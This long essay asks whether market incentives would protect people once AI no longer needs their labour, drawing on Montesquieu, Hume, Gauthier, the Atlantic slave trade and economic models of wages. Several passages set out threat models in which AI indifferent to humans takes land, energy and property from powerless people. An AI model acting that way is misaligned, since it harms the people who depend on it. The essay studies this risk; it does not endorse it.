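# Whether market incentives would protect humans who lose bargaining power to AI

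## The question, and what the history of trade suggests about it

The gentle commerce thesis (*doux commerce*) is the claim that trade makes people and nations more peaceable and fair. It took shape in eighteenth-century Europe, and its best-known wording comes from the French jurist Montesquieu, who published *The Spirit of the Laws* in 1748. Much of people's everyday confidence in markets still rests on a version of this idea. They expect a shop to treat its customers decently because it wants them back, and they expect an employer who abuses staff to eventually struggle to hire.

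If AI systems come to do nearly all work more cheaply than people, and firms run by AI can sell to one another, people may have little to offer that anyone with power wants. Optimists expect market incentives to keep protecting people anyway, because trade with humans would still yield something and because secure property and reliable contracts are useful to every trader, including AI. Sceptics reply that trade protected hardly anyone except those who could refuse it or fight back. The two sides disagree about whom trade protected in the past and how far that history applies to AI.

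### Incentive and character

Montesquieu opened book XX of his work (*About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce* in a 2024 translation) by saying that commerce cures destructive prejudices. He thought it "almost a general rule" that gentle morals and commerce occur together, because traders see how other nations live, make comparisons, and become less ferocious. In the next chapter he gave a different reason. Two nations that trade come to depend on each other, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling, and this mutual need leads to peace.

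These chapters describe two ways that trade can make people behave well. It gives them an incentive, which lasts as long as the other side has something to offer and could take it elsewhere. It also shapes their character, forming habits and norms that may outlast the incentive that first produced them. The difference becomes important if one side stops needing the other, because the incentive then fails at once, while character might hold for some time.

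Hirschman (1982) surveyed some three centuries of argument about what markets do to morals in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, and found the eighteenth-century writers vague about how commerce was supposed to improve people. The most detailed account he could find came from a handbook of commerce by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704, which combined character with incentive. Ricard's merchant learns to be deliberate, honest and prudent, but he also avoids public scandal for fear of damaging his credit standing. Ricard conceded that the merchant might avoid vice only in his outward behaviour. An observer cannot tell a reformed merchant from a careful one until credit standing stops mattering, so centuries of decent dealing between merchants who needed each other are weak evidence that commerce improved their character.

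Montesquieu was less sure that trade improves character than his reputation suggests. In the opening chapter, which Liberty Fund reprints, he remarked that commercial laws corrupt the purest morals even as they refine the most barbarous. In the next chapter, he wrote that the spirit of commerce unites nations but not individuals. People who act from that spirit alone, he said, do even the smallest humane act only for money. Trade gives them an exact sense of justice, which is opposed to robbery but also to the virtue of setting aside one's own interest for others. A trading partner with only that sense of justice would keep its contracts with people but feel no obligation to those without one.

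Montesquieu makes his most persuasive case for incentive in book XXI. Medieval kings, including John of England, imprisoned and tortured Jewish merchants to get their money. Montesquieu credited the merchants with inventing the letter of exchange, a paper claim that let them move wealth abroad unseen, though historians now regard this origin story as a legend. Once the richest traders held property that no prince could find, he argued, violent exactions were no longer profitable and rulers had to govern more prudently. The kings had wanted the money all along, but they became milder when its owners could move it out of reach.

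From the nineteenth century on, critics reversed the character mechanism, arguing that markets wear away the morals on which they rest. Hirschman called this the self-destruction thesis. The economist Fred Hirsch gave its most developed modern version in 1976. He argued that truth, trust, restraint and obligation were inherited from older religious and communal life, and that a society organised around individual advantage was using them up. The sociologist Émile Durkheim had earlier objected that shared interest ties people together only for moments, since interest is "what is least constant in the world". Hirschman thought both sides could be right, with commerce depleting and replenishing the moral basis of society at the same time. Which effect is stronger would then depend on circumstances. *Moral Views of Market Society*, a later review of the research by Fourcade and Healy, found the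 rival views still in circulation.

Hirschman also observed that economists could never use the idea that trade improves character to defend their ideal market, in which large numbers of anonymous, fully informed buyers and sellers accept the going price. Trust and fellow feeling grow where people bargain, complain, adjust and meet again, and traders in that market don't have enough contact to form ties. Dealings between a person and a fast automated counterpart could resemble this anonymous kind of trade. A more basic problem is that all these writers were describing what trade does to human beings. An AI system gets its dispositions from its training, and if it ends up caring about people, that will be a matter of alignment (the degree to which an AI's own goals include human wellbeing) and may owe nothing to commerce.

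### Traders and captives on the West African coast

Hirschman noted in passing that the commercial expansion of the centuries before the Industrial Revolution was often violent, and that the violence fell mainly on the societies of Africa, Asia and America that Europeans were entering. The Atlantic slave trade is an especially clear case, because some of the people involved in each transaction could refuse and others could not. Law (1994), in *‘Here is No Resisting the Country’*, warned against projecting the European conquests of the late nineteenth century onto this earlier period. On much of the coast Europeans had to pay, honour their debts and negotiate. Lovejoy (2007), in *Patterns in regulation and collaboration in the slave trade of West Africa*, described how British merchants adjusted to local rules at Bonny and Old Calabar, two ports in what is now south-eastern Nigeria, where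 Africans did not allow them beyond the port. At Old Calabar a secret society of adult men, *ekpe*, settled disputes and enforced debts. It several times kept British ships from leaving harbour because their captains had not paid tariffs or had seized people whom they held only as security. Even the European forts elsewhere on the coast involved some recognition of African sovereignty, and their walls were more a defence against rival Europeans than against Africans. Europeans could accept these terms without any affection for the Africans they dealt with. In 1764 the English governor at Cape Coast ordered laced hats and silver-headed canes as presents for the local elite, and specified that the hats should be gaudy and need not be fine. The historian Walter Rodney, by contrast, held that Europe's economic power decided from the beginning what Africa would export, with armed force as a last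 resort. If Rodney was right, the African merchants on the coast bargained from a weaker position than Law and Lovejoy suggest.

On either view the captives had no bargaining position, because they were the goods being traded. By Lovejoy's figures, the trade carried over 6.3 million people out of West Africa between the middle of the sixteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth. Demand for them was high. James H. Sweet recounts that in August 1767 nine slave ships were working the waters around Old Calabar, seven of them large vessels that each expected to buy 500 people. This demand brought the captives no share of the price and no better treatment, because they could neither refuse to be sold nor punish the sellers. Good faith between the merchants made things worse for them. European merchants advanced goods on credit, and African traders secured the loans with human pawns, usually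 relatives. *The Business of Slaving* (Lovejoy and Richardson 2001) traced this practice in many places along the coast, though not everywhere. Lovejoy argued that without such security there would have been less credit and fewer captives. The pawns had some protection, but not reliably. When a trader defaulted, captains sometimes hesitated to sail off with his relatives, and on other occasions they did it.

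Some people escaped the trade for reasons that had little to do with their usefulness. In the Muslim interior of West Africa, scholars such as Ahmad Bābā of Timbuktu (1556–1627) taught that only unbelief justified enslaving someone, and Muslim governments and merchants restricted sales to Christian Europeans. Families could also ransom captives, often at twice the market price. Lovejoy attributed the small number of captives who reached the Atlantic from Muslim areas mostly to these religious and political constraints. So a norm can protect people who have no bargaining power. But this norm did not come from commerce, and it did not protect non-Muslims from slavery within the region. It also seems to have weakened in the eighteenth century as American demand for slaves rose.

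The slave trade shows that demand for people's labour does not protect them if they are not free to leave. But AI could create a situation closer to one in which nobody wants people even as forced labour, and the slave trade is not evidence of what would happen to them then.

Adam Smith attributed European abuses overseas to an imbalance of force. In book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he called the discovery of America and the sea route to the East Indies the greatest events in recorded history, and thought that linking distant parts of the world would tend to benefit everyone. But for the native peoples of the East and West Indies, he wrote, "dreadful misfortunes" had wiped out every commercial gain. He blamed an accident of timing, since Europeans happened to be so much stronger when they made these discoveries that they could commit any injustice with impunity. He thought independent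 nations would respect each other's rights only if "equality of courage and force" made them fear each other.

Smith went on to say that nothing was more likely to produce such equality than commerce itself, which carries knowledge and improvements from country to country. On this account, trade protects the weak indirectly, by making them stronger. The idea applies poorly to humans and AI. A nation can learn gunnery from another nation, but buying an AI's services does not teach a person to think at its speed. People might gain strength by owning AI systems, but much would then depend on whose instructions those systems actually follow.

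Smith was also writing about independent nations, which have no court above them. Within a state, weak people have rights against strong ones because police and judges enforce those rights, and an optimist can say that AI-run firms would be subject to the same law. The usual reply is that people may lose their influence over the state along with their place in the economy, a worry known as gradual disempowerment. David Hume had gone further than Smith, arguing that creatures too weak to make their resentment felt would have no claim in justice.

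### Leverage and the terms of a bargain

Unlike the captives, the coastal merchants had leverage. Leverage is whatever a party can do to make another treat it well, and it takes two forms. Withdrawal means refusing to supply labour, goods, custom or cooperation that the other side wants, as when a merchant sold his next consignment to a different captain. Retaliation means punishing a party for harm it has done, as when *ekpe* held a ship in harbour.

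The value of withdrawing from a bargain depends on what both sides would do next. Economists use the term "disagreement point" for what each side ends up with if they reach no bargain. Old Calabar had trouble bargaining because it could not keep its tolls competitive with Bonny's, and a captain who disliked the terms at one port could try the other.

Suppose a person and an AI-run firm (a company whose management and work are done by AI, whoever owns it) can together produce goods worth 100. Without a deal, the firm could produce 40 by itself, and the person could get 20 from a plot of land. Cooperation therefore adds 40 to the total of these two fallbacks. If they split that gain evenly, a common assumption in bargaining theory, each gets its fallback plus 20, so the person receives 40 and the firm 60. In general, the person receives 100 plus the person's own fallback minus the firm's, all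 divided by two.

| Situation | Person's fallback | Firm's fallback | Person receives | Firm receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm needs the person's work | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Better AI lets the firm do most of it alone | 20 | 70 | 25 | 75 |
| The firm then ruins the person's plot | 0 | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| The person can answer with damage of 20 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 75 |

In the second row, the person is as skilled and hard-working as before, and loses 15 only because the firm has a better alternative. In the third row, the person's own fallback disappears and their share drops by another 10. The firm gains those 10, which gives it a motive to ruin the person's plot. In the last row, the person can impose a loss of 20 on the firm unless the two settle. That threat cancels the firm's gain from ruining the plot and so removes the motive. The example is optimistic in assuming that the firm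 bargains at all, because a party that can easily seize what it wants has a fallback that includes whatever it can seize.

### What people could lose, and to whom

Most discussion of AI begins with the loss of the need for human labour. The example represents this loss as a rise in the firm's fallback from 40 to 70. If the fallback reached 100, the person would have nothing to sell.

Firms might also stop needing people as customers. The sociologist Georg Simmel, whom Hirschman quotes, thought that competition for buyers made sellers attend to other people's wishes as closely as love does. But sellers compete for buyers who can pay, and most people pay out of wages. If demand for labour collapsed, they would have much less to spend unless they had property or public support to live on. AI-run firms that sell mainly to each other might lose little business as a result.

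The power to retaliate includes lawsuits, votes, sabotage, revolt and, ultimately, the ability to switch a machine off. People who do no paid work can still vote and sue, so this power could survive the loss of the other two protections. People could also lose it first, if AI took over policing and defence while human labour was still worth something. Historical groups have usually lost one of these protections and kept some part of the others, so parallels with them need care.

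It also matters whether people face an AI system with its own goals or an AI-run firm owned by a few people. The AI system might want nothing that people make, and its treatment of them would depend on its alignment and on what they could still do to it. The firm's owners have families and reputations, can be imprisoned, and may care what others think of them. But they would need other people less than any previous elite did, since past rulers had to keep soldiers, clerks and farmers at least minimally content. An AI that faithfully obeyed its owners would remove the danger of an AI with hostile goals but leave everyone else dependent on the owners' goodwill. The history of human elites is direct evidence about how such owners would behave, but only an analogy, and perhaps a loose one, for an AI with its own goals.

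### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A claim that markets "would protect people" can mean that people would still be paid for their work, that they would keep what they own, or that they would be no worse off than they were before advanced AI (the pre-AI baseline).

The outcomes do not imply one another. The person in the second row of the table is still paid and still owns the plot, but has 25, compared with a baseline of 40. The person in the third row no longer owns the plot but is still paid. Someone on a generous public pension might have no paid work and little property and still be above the baseline. Owning assets also protects people less than it seems to if rents and energy prices rise, because a family can keep all its savings but be able to buy only half as much with them.

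Much of the confusion comes from a correct result in economics, that voluntary trade leaves both sides better off than if they refused to trade. They can still be worse off than they were in the past. The person who accepts 25 gets 5 more than the plot alone would provide, but 15 less than before the firm's AI improved. So people might be unable to live on their wages even if AI went on hiring them, and respect for property would do little for the many people who own almost none.

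## Philosophical arguments about justice towards those who cannot resist

### Hume's weak creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that justice, by which he mostly meant respect for property and promises, exists only because it is useful. In the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he defended this view by imagining changes to the circumstances of human life, one at a time, and asking whether the rules of justice would survive. If nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would divide goods into mine and yours, just as nobody claims to own the air. Property would also serve no purpose if people cared about each other's interests as much as their own, and Hume thought that close families come near to caring in this way. Extreme want suspends the rules too, so after a shipwreck people may seize whatever will save them, no matter who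 owned it.

Hume then imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans. They were so much weaker in body and mind that they could not resist at all, and could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought humanity would oblige people to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain people in dealing with them. The creatures could have no property that anyone had to respect, and would have to give up whatever their masters wanted. His reason was again that the rules would be useless, because "no inconvenience ever results" to the strong from using a power so secure. He would not even call such dealings society, which he thought requires some degree of equality.

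The creatures could still be useful. Hume imagined them in "servile obedience", so their masters could presumably put them to work, and according to *Hume on Resentment*, a commentary on the passage, they can obey, hand over possessions and resent their inferior status. But they have no leverage, because they can neither withhold anything nor retaliate. The captives for whom merchants at Old Calabar paid high prices were in the same position.

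Two of Hume's three real cases were animals and colonised peoples. Animals, he said, are plainly in this position. The superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians", his term for the peoples they had colonised, tempted Europeans to imagine that the same was true there, and they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". "Imagine" suggests that he thought them mistaken. The example also undermines the comforting half of his conclusion, that humanity would secure gentle treatment, because the colonised peoples did not receive it.

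His remaining case is women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery and barred from owning property. The men were strong enough to maintain this if they stayed united, but he thought women could commonly "break the confederacy" through their social skill and charm. The explanation is patronising, but it contains a serious point about coalitions. The weak can escape if they give some of the strong a reason to break ranks. People facing many rival AI systems might hope to escape in a similar way, but at least one of those systems would have to want something from them or care what happened to them.

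Hume also had a version of the gentle commerce thesis. In his account, rules of justice begin inside the family, spread to a whole society when families unite, and spread further when societies deal with each other for mutual convenience. At every stage they extend only as far as they are useful. He thought history had mostly extended these rules to more people, but his explanation equally implies that they would cover fewer people if the dealings that made them useful ended.

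### Morality as a bargain

Contractarians go further than Hume by trying to derive all of morality from what self-interested people would agree to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, they give people two motives for accepting moral rules, which are that others can hurt them and that everyone can gain by cooperating. These motives correspond closely to the two forms of leverage, retaliation and withdrawal, and a party with neither motive has no reason to accept the rules.

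Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, so everyone has cause to fear everyone else and to accept a ruler who keeps the peace. Adam Smith's remark about nations and equality of force expresses a similar idea. Hobbes also considered a being without equals. He based God's right to rule on irresistible power, and added that a man with such power would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes's reply to the "Fool", who asks why anybody should keep a promise when breaking it pays, also depends on human weakness. He answered that a known cheat will find no allies, and that nobody can survive alone. This argument would give an agent that could survive alone no reason to keep its promises.

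The most developed modern version is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). People who cooperate are usually tempted to cheat while the others keep their word, but if they all cheat, they all do badly. Gauthier argued that they do better if they become the kind of people who keep agreements with others of the same kind. In his view, morality consists of the terms that rational bargainers would agree to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought they would minimize the largest relative concession, which is the largest fraction of their possible gain that any of them gives up. For the person and the firm who could produce 100 together, this rule gives the same even split of the gain as before, because any other split makes one of them concede more than half.

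Gauthier added a condition, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may enter the bargain with an advantage gained by making others worse off. This protects weak partners. A firm that ruined the person's plot to improve its terms would have to bargain as if the plot were intact, and the person would get 25 instead of 15. But he derived the condition from what people need to cooperate over time. If the firm can make all 100 by itself, it gains nothing from cooperating, so the theory gives it no reason to leave the plot alone.

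He accepted consequences of this kind. Animals and severely disabled people are not parties to his agreement, because the parties would gain nothing from including them. In his book he calls care for the handicapped the "primary problem" when "the services required exceed any possible products". In 2013 he stopped treating the matter as a bargain and proposed that cooperators should make the smallest proportionate gain among them as large as possible. Their motive was still self-interest, so the revision did little for anyone they had no reason to cooperate with.

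### Humans as the weak party

All these writers assumed that humans would be the strong party or would face each other as rough equals. *Artificial Persons* (2026) traces that rough equality to features of the human body, such as vulnerability to injury, a limited lifespan and the inability to be in two places at once. An AI system that can run as many copies may have none of these features.

If AI systems could get everything they wanted without human help, and people could not resist or punish them, an AI with no concern for people would have no reason of mutual advantage to pay them, keep promises to them or respect their property. Like the creatures in Hume's example, people would keep their possessions only as long as the AI systems permitted it.

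The argument removes one reason for restraint without supplying a motive for harm, so an AI that wanted nothing people had might leave them alone. It also covers only an extreme case, since Hume's creatures are incapable of *all* resistance, and people who could still fight back effectively would be better placed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that AI would leave people alone, which is that developers design it to do what humans do. The paper therefore compares AI to an invasive species, which competes for the same niche, rather than to a predator, which depends on its prey.

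Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, agrees with optimists that if AI made the economy enormous, keeping people comfortable would take a tiny share of its resources, but points out that an AI indifferent to people would still have no reason to do it. An optimist could apply Hume's first example, in which nobody bothers with property because there is plenty for all, only if everybody had more than they wanted, and an AI with an open-ended goal could find a use for any amount of land and energy.

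The only protection left to Hume's weak creatures was their masters' kindness, and he had grounds for thinking it was real. Later in the *Enquiry*, he argued that people feel sympathy even when they have nothing to gain. A man out walking is less willing to tread on a stranger's gouty toes than on the pavement, and people admire good deeds done centuries ago in countries they will never see. But Hume was describing human nature, and the argument from weakness cannot show whether an AI would have anything like this sympathy.

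Philosophers have tried to extend the social contract to powerless people, but most of their proposals work less well when the strong party is an AI. Lawrence Becker suggested a form of social insurance, in which everyone supports care for people who can never contribute, because anyone might come to need such care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that healthy people who know their lower risk would not want to pay equal premiums. This objection is stronger for an AI, which runs no risk of becoming a disabled human. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) raises a similar difficulty for John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society. People who try this exercise rarely consider that they might be a cow, and AI systems might likewise leave out humans.

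Another proposal relies on a third party. In an example that the encyclopedia takes from Andrew Cohen's work, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also grants moral standing to his dog. The dog gains protection without having any power. People could be protected in the same way if an AI needed the cooperation of someone who insisted on it. Their protection would then depend on that party's preferences, as the dog's depends on Bob's, and Bob may drop his condition if Jane demands too much in return for meeting it.

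### What the strong owe and what they will do

Many philosophers reject the idea that justice depends on power. The British political theorist Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice*, distinguished justice as mutual advantage from justice as impartiality, and sided with impartiality. *Someone Else's Shoes*, in the London Review of Books, explains that a bargain for mutual advantage preserves the inequality the parties start with, because the weak settle for less for fear that the strong will refuse to deal. Barry thought this flaw was fatal because people do not choose the power they start with, so it cannot provide an impartial basis for anything. He also noted that people ordinarily think justice matters most when power is very unequal, which is when Hume said it no longer applied.

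In *Beyond the Social Contract*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004) finds the assumption of rough equality even in Rawls, whom she admires and who accepted Hume's account of when justice applies. Her main example is Sesha, a young woman with cerebral palsy and severe mental disability, who loves music and hugs her parents but will never walk, talk or read. A theory in which people who are equal and "fully cooperating" design society among themselves leaves Sesha as an afterthought. Nussbaum replies that people live together out of love and compassion as well as for advantage, and that every ordinary life includes dependence on others, in childhood, in illness and increasingly in old age.

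Barry and Nussbaum are persuasive about what the strong owe, but even if they are completely right, an AI-run firm could still take the person's plot. Slavery, for example, flourished for centuries although it was wrong. Hume's passage blurs this distinction between what the powerful owe and what they will do. A rule against robbing the weak creatures would be extremely useful to the creatures, and he could call it useless only by counting its usefulness to their masters alone. That is hard to defend as an account of what is right, but much more plausible as a prediction of which rules a powerful group will keep if it considers only its own interests. We need the prediction to judge whether markets would protect people, because market incentives work through what traders stand to gain or lose.

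A moral truth might still affect behaviour if a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover it and act on it. According to a post from Oxford University Press (2015), Kantians expect the desires of rational beings to converge as they learn more, while followers of Hume think that any amount of knowledge can go with any desires. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that even an AI that had found the right moral code might not follow it, since selfish motives often outweigh moral ones in humans. The Kantian view may be correct, but it would be uncertain protection for humans.

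Nussbaum's examples offer some evidence that societies can come to protect people who have nothing to offer and no way to threaten anyone. In another era, she writes, Sesha would probably have died in infancy or lived in an institution with minimal care. People like her have gained little bargaining power since then, yet some of them now live far better. Their protection comes through parents and fellow citizens who have leverage and use it on behalf of people they love. If all of humanity were the weak party, it would have no relatives among the strong, except where human owners still controlled the AI.

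### Care, habit and rules

If justice rests only on mutual advantage, a party that needs nobody and fears nobody has no reason to protect people who are useless to it. Any protection would have to come from care, habit or a wider system of rules. Gauthier put some faith in habit, expecting people who live by fair cooperation to come to value it, and the people they cooperate with, for their own sake. This is the old idea that trade improves character, which critics have often doubted even for human beings.

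Rules can protect the powerless even if no one cares about their welfare. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf showed that self-interested people could maintain a convention of supporting those who contribute nothing, provided that they stopped cooperating with anyone who neglected this duty. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* accepts this as proof that such a society is possible, but grants that nothing guarantees it. AI systems might likewise respect human property because they all gain from a general rule of respecting property. But they might instead adopt a rule that covered only themselves, as slave traders honoured their debts to one another. If people have no leverage left, they cannot enforce the general rule themselves, and Mohseni argues that their safety then depends on the alignment of whoever does enforce it.

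## Economic models of what human work and custom would be worth

If self-interest is all that restrains a powerful party, people are safe only to the extent that it would be worse off without them. Economists have tried to work out how much worse off it would be once AI can do most or all work. Their models mostly assume competitive markets in which everyone respects property rights. Ruling out theft favours the optimists, but economists still disagree about whether people could live on their wages.

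### Why a worse worker can still find work

The optimists' main argument is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other things to make that good than its trading partner does. Even someone who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. In one of his examples, a given amount of computing produces $1,000 of value per hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing could produce $2,000 per hour as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would therefore lose $1,000 of value per hour, so the human should see the patient.

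The argument requires a limit on AI that does not also limit people. Smith thinks computing power is one, because human brains and muscles don't need chips. Critics often reply that computing will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that a richer world will also find more valuable uses for computing, so using AI for minor tasks will always mean giving up some of those uses.

History seems to support the optimists. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (Tabarrok, 2025) says that workers have received 50 to 60% of total output for at least 200 years, although machines took over almost every task that people did in 1800. Less skilled workers' incomes rose over the same period, even as population growth and better transport exposed them to competition from many millions of people who were better than them at everything. Tabarrok first credited comparative advantage for the rise in incomes, but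 a month later, in *What About The Horses?* (2025), he attributed it mostly to better technology and more capital per worker. Whether labour's share has stayed constant is also disputed. Tabarrok attributes its recent fall in the United States to mismeasurement, but *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* finds a decline even after adjusting for measurement bias.

### A wage too low to live on

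A small example shows what comparative advantage does and does not guarantee. Suppose an AI and a person can each make two goods, A and B.

| | Units of A in an hour | Units of B in an hour | What one unit of B costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 A |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 A |

The AI is better at making both goods, but it gives up 10 A for every B it makes, while the person gives up only 1. The person should therefore make B and trade it for A. The price of a B will be between 1 A and 10 A. Below 1 A, the person would rather make A, and above 10 A, buyers would have the AI make B instead. At best, the person earns 10 A an hour, ten times what they could make without trading.

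Now suppose the land and energy that keep the person alive for that hour could instead run the AI for 0.2 hours. The AI would make 20 A in that time, so its owner would pay up to 20 A for the land and energy, and the person has to match that. The subsistence wage, the pay that just covers the food, land and energy a person needs to live, is therefore 20 A. Comparative advantage still holds and the person still has work, but they can earn at most 10 A, which is not enough to live on.

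Improving the AI makes the problem worse. If it doubled its output of both goods, it would still give up 10 A for every B, so the highest possible wage would stay at 10 A while subsistence rose to 40 A. Whether people can live on their wages depends on whether they or the AI get more out of the same land and energy. In the original example, the resources that support an hour of human work yield 1 B if they go to the person and 2 B if they go to the AI. Comparative advantage doesn't affect this comparison because it only determines who should make which good.

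Smith concedes that energy limits people as well as AI, and that if more energy could always be turned into more computing, it might make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He gives two precedents in which markets sent local resources to distant buyers. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

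He thinks the exception may not apply, for two reasons. First, chips may stay scarcer than energy. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, whereas energy prices have changed little. Without spare chips, the person's land and energy could not run the AI for an extra 0.2 of an hour, so the price of that land and energy would not rise to 20 A. Second, governments would probably restrict AI's use of resources or tax its owners before letting people starve. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for legal limits on data centres, in which case voters and lawmakers would be protecting people from the market.

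Comparative advantage also leaves out the cost of dealing with a human worker. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that firms would build production lines around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people cannot read. Trammell agreed and added that one slow or unreliable human step could spoil the finished product. In the example, if accommodating the person cost the firm 10 A an hour, the firm would pay no wage.

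### What happens to wages as AI improves

The example describes a single moment, whereas growth models follow an economy as technology improves and people invest. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks complement each other, so having plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

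In this model, automation first raises wages and later lowers them. At first, machines take over routine tasks and people concentrate on the rest, where labour is scarce. Eventually too many workers crowd into too few tasks. In one illustration with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before that share reaches 91%. A long record of rising wages, such as the two centuries Tabarrok relies on, is therefore weak evidence about the last stages of automation.

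Investment pushes wages up, because additional machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. The long-run outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, machines reach it in a finite time and wages collapse, no matter how much people save. If there is no limit, wages can grow forever, as long as machines don't automate the remaining tasks too quickly. With the values Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, wages stop growing in the long run if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by more than 18% a year. Two of their four simulated cases end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can.

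| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Share shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None left after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | None left after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

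Wages "collapse" in the model when a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. The starting values in the simulations imply a drop of nearly two-thirds from the initial wage, which would leave anyone living only on wages well below the pre-AI baseline. The model has no price for food, so it cannot show whether people could live on what remained. It also has a single representative household that supplies all labour and owns all capital, and this household becomes very rich while its wages collapse. People who own little capital would experience only the fall in wages.

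In this model, wages can collapse while a few tasks still require humans, because wages reflect what one more worker adds. If everyone stopped work at once, those tasks would go undone and output would fall to zero. Workers whose individual labour was worth almost nothing could therefore still have enormous leverage together, if they could organise a general strike. They would lose that leverage once machines could do every task.

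### Restrepo's economy, in which nobody would miss human workers

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines what happens after that point. He assumes that AI can do any work if it has enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, is work the economy needs more of to keep growing. Supplementary work, which may include hospitality and the arts, can stay fixed in amount while the economy grows indefinitely. Restrepo shows that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, while firms may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

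If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the computing it would take to reproduce everything human workers do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Before AGI, human and machine contributions multiplied each other. Now they simply add up. Each worker's wage settles at the cost of the computing that would replace that worker. People in supplementary work that AI has not taken over earn less than this replacement cost, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs too.

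When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it may make both goods, and its costs then set the price. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which many people take to mean that each side specialises. In the earlier example, an AI economy large enough to make B as well as A would fix the price of B at 10 A, however rich it became.

Labour's share of income is H divided by Q + H, which approaches zero as computing grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. On those figures, eight billion people would contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that after AGI nobody would miss them. If every worker went on strike then, the economy would lose only what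 it had been paying them. Its independence, the share of output that AI could produce without humans, would be close to 100%.

In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. To prove this, he imagines a representative group of workers moving to a zone without AI and producing what they did before. The market must pay workers as a whole at least what they could make there. Otherwise, moving them would increase total output, and a competitive economy has already made all such improvements. Individual wages can still fall. People with rare skills would lose their wage premium once AI matched them, suddenly if AI had lacked the right algorithm and gradually if it had lacked enough computing power.

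The proof also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would need land and energy, and Restrepo grants that they would have to compete with AI for them. He expects AI to increase the supply of both. Even if it did not, he argues, the total of wages and income from land would still rise, though this would help only people who own land.

The same assumption helps explain why he is more optimistic about wages than Korinek and Suh. His workers use no machines before AGI, so they can recreate their old economy with only their own labour. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers' wages depend partly on capital, which moves to other tasks as automation spreads. To recreate the old economy, these workers would need to own or rent that capital.

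In both models, the outlook for wages improves if AI also does scientific research. Better technology then multiplies whatever people produce, and wages can keep rising even as labour's share disappears. The outlook worsens if something essential, such as land or minerals, is in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add such an input to their business-as-usual case, with a 10% share of output, wages peak after about 10 years and labour loses its scarcity value after about 25. They think better technology and fixed supply will probably both affect wages, but they did not combine them in one model. The models therefore do not show which effect would be larger, and whether people can live on their wages may depend on that.

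### Forecasts of wages below subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI in January 2025, Matthew Barnett gives a chance of roughly 1 in 3 that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and 2 in 3 within 100. If the amount of land is fixed, doubling the number of workers and machines less than doubles output, so each additional worker is worth less. Technical progress can outweigh this for a long time, but he expects scarcity to push wages down eventually because productivity cannot grow for ever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would make the economy about 10¹²⁹ times as productive, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

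Before the Industrial Revolution, wages tended towards subsistence but could not stay below it, because when workers starved, labour became scarcer and wages rose. AI would remove this floor. Wages could keep falling until they reached the cost of running an AI, which might need less energy than a person for the same work.

These probabilities are Barnett's guesses, not results of his equations. His argument is stronger about the direction of wages than about timing, since a crash within 20 years would probably require AI workers to multiply much faster than the factories, roads and equipment they need. He stresses that he is forecasting wages, not welfare, because people could live on dividends, public benefits or charity.

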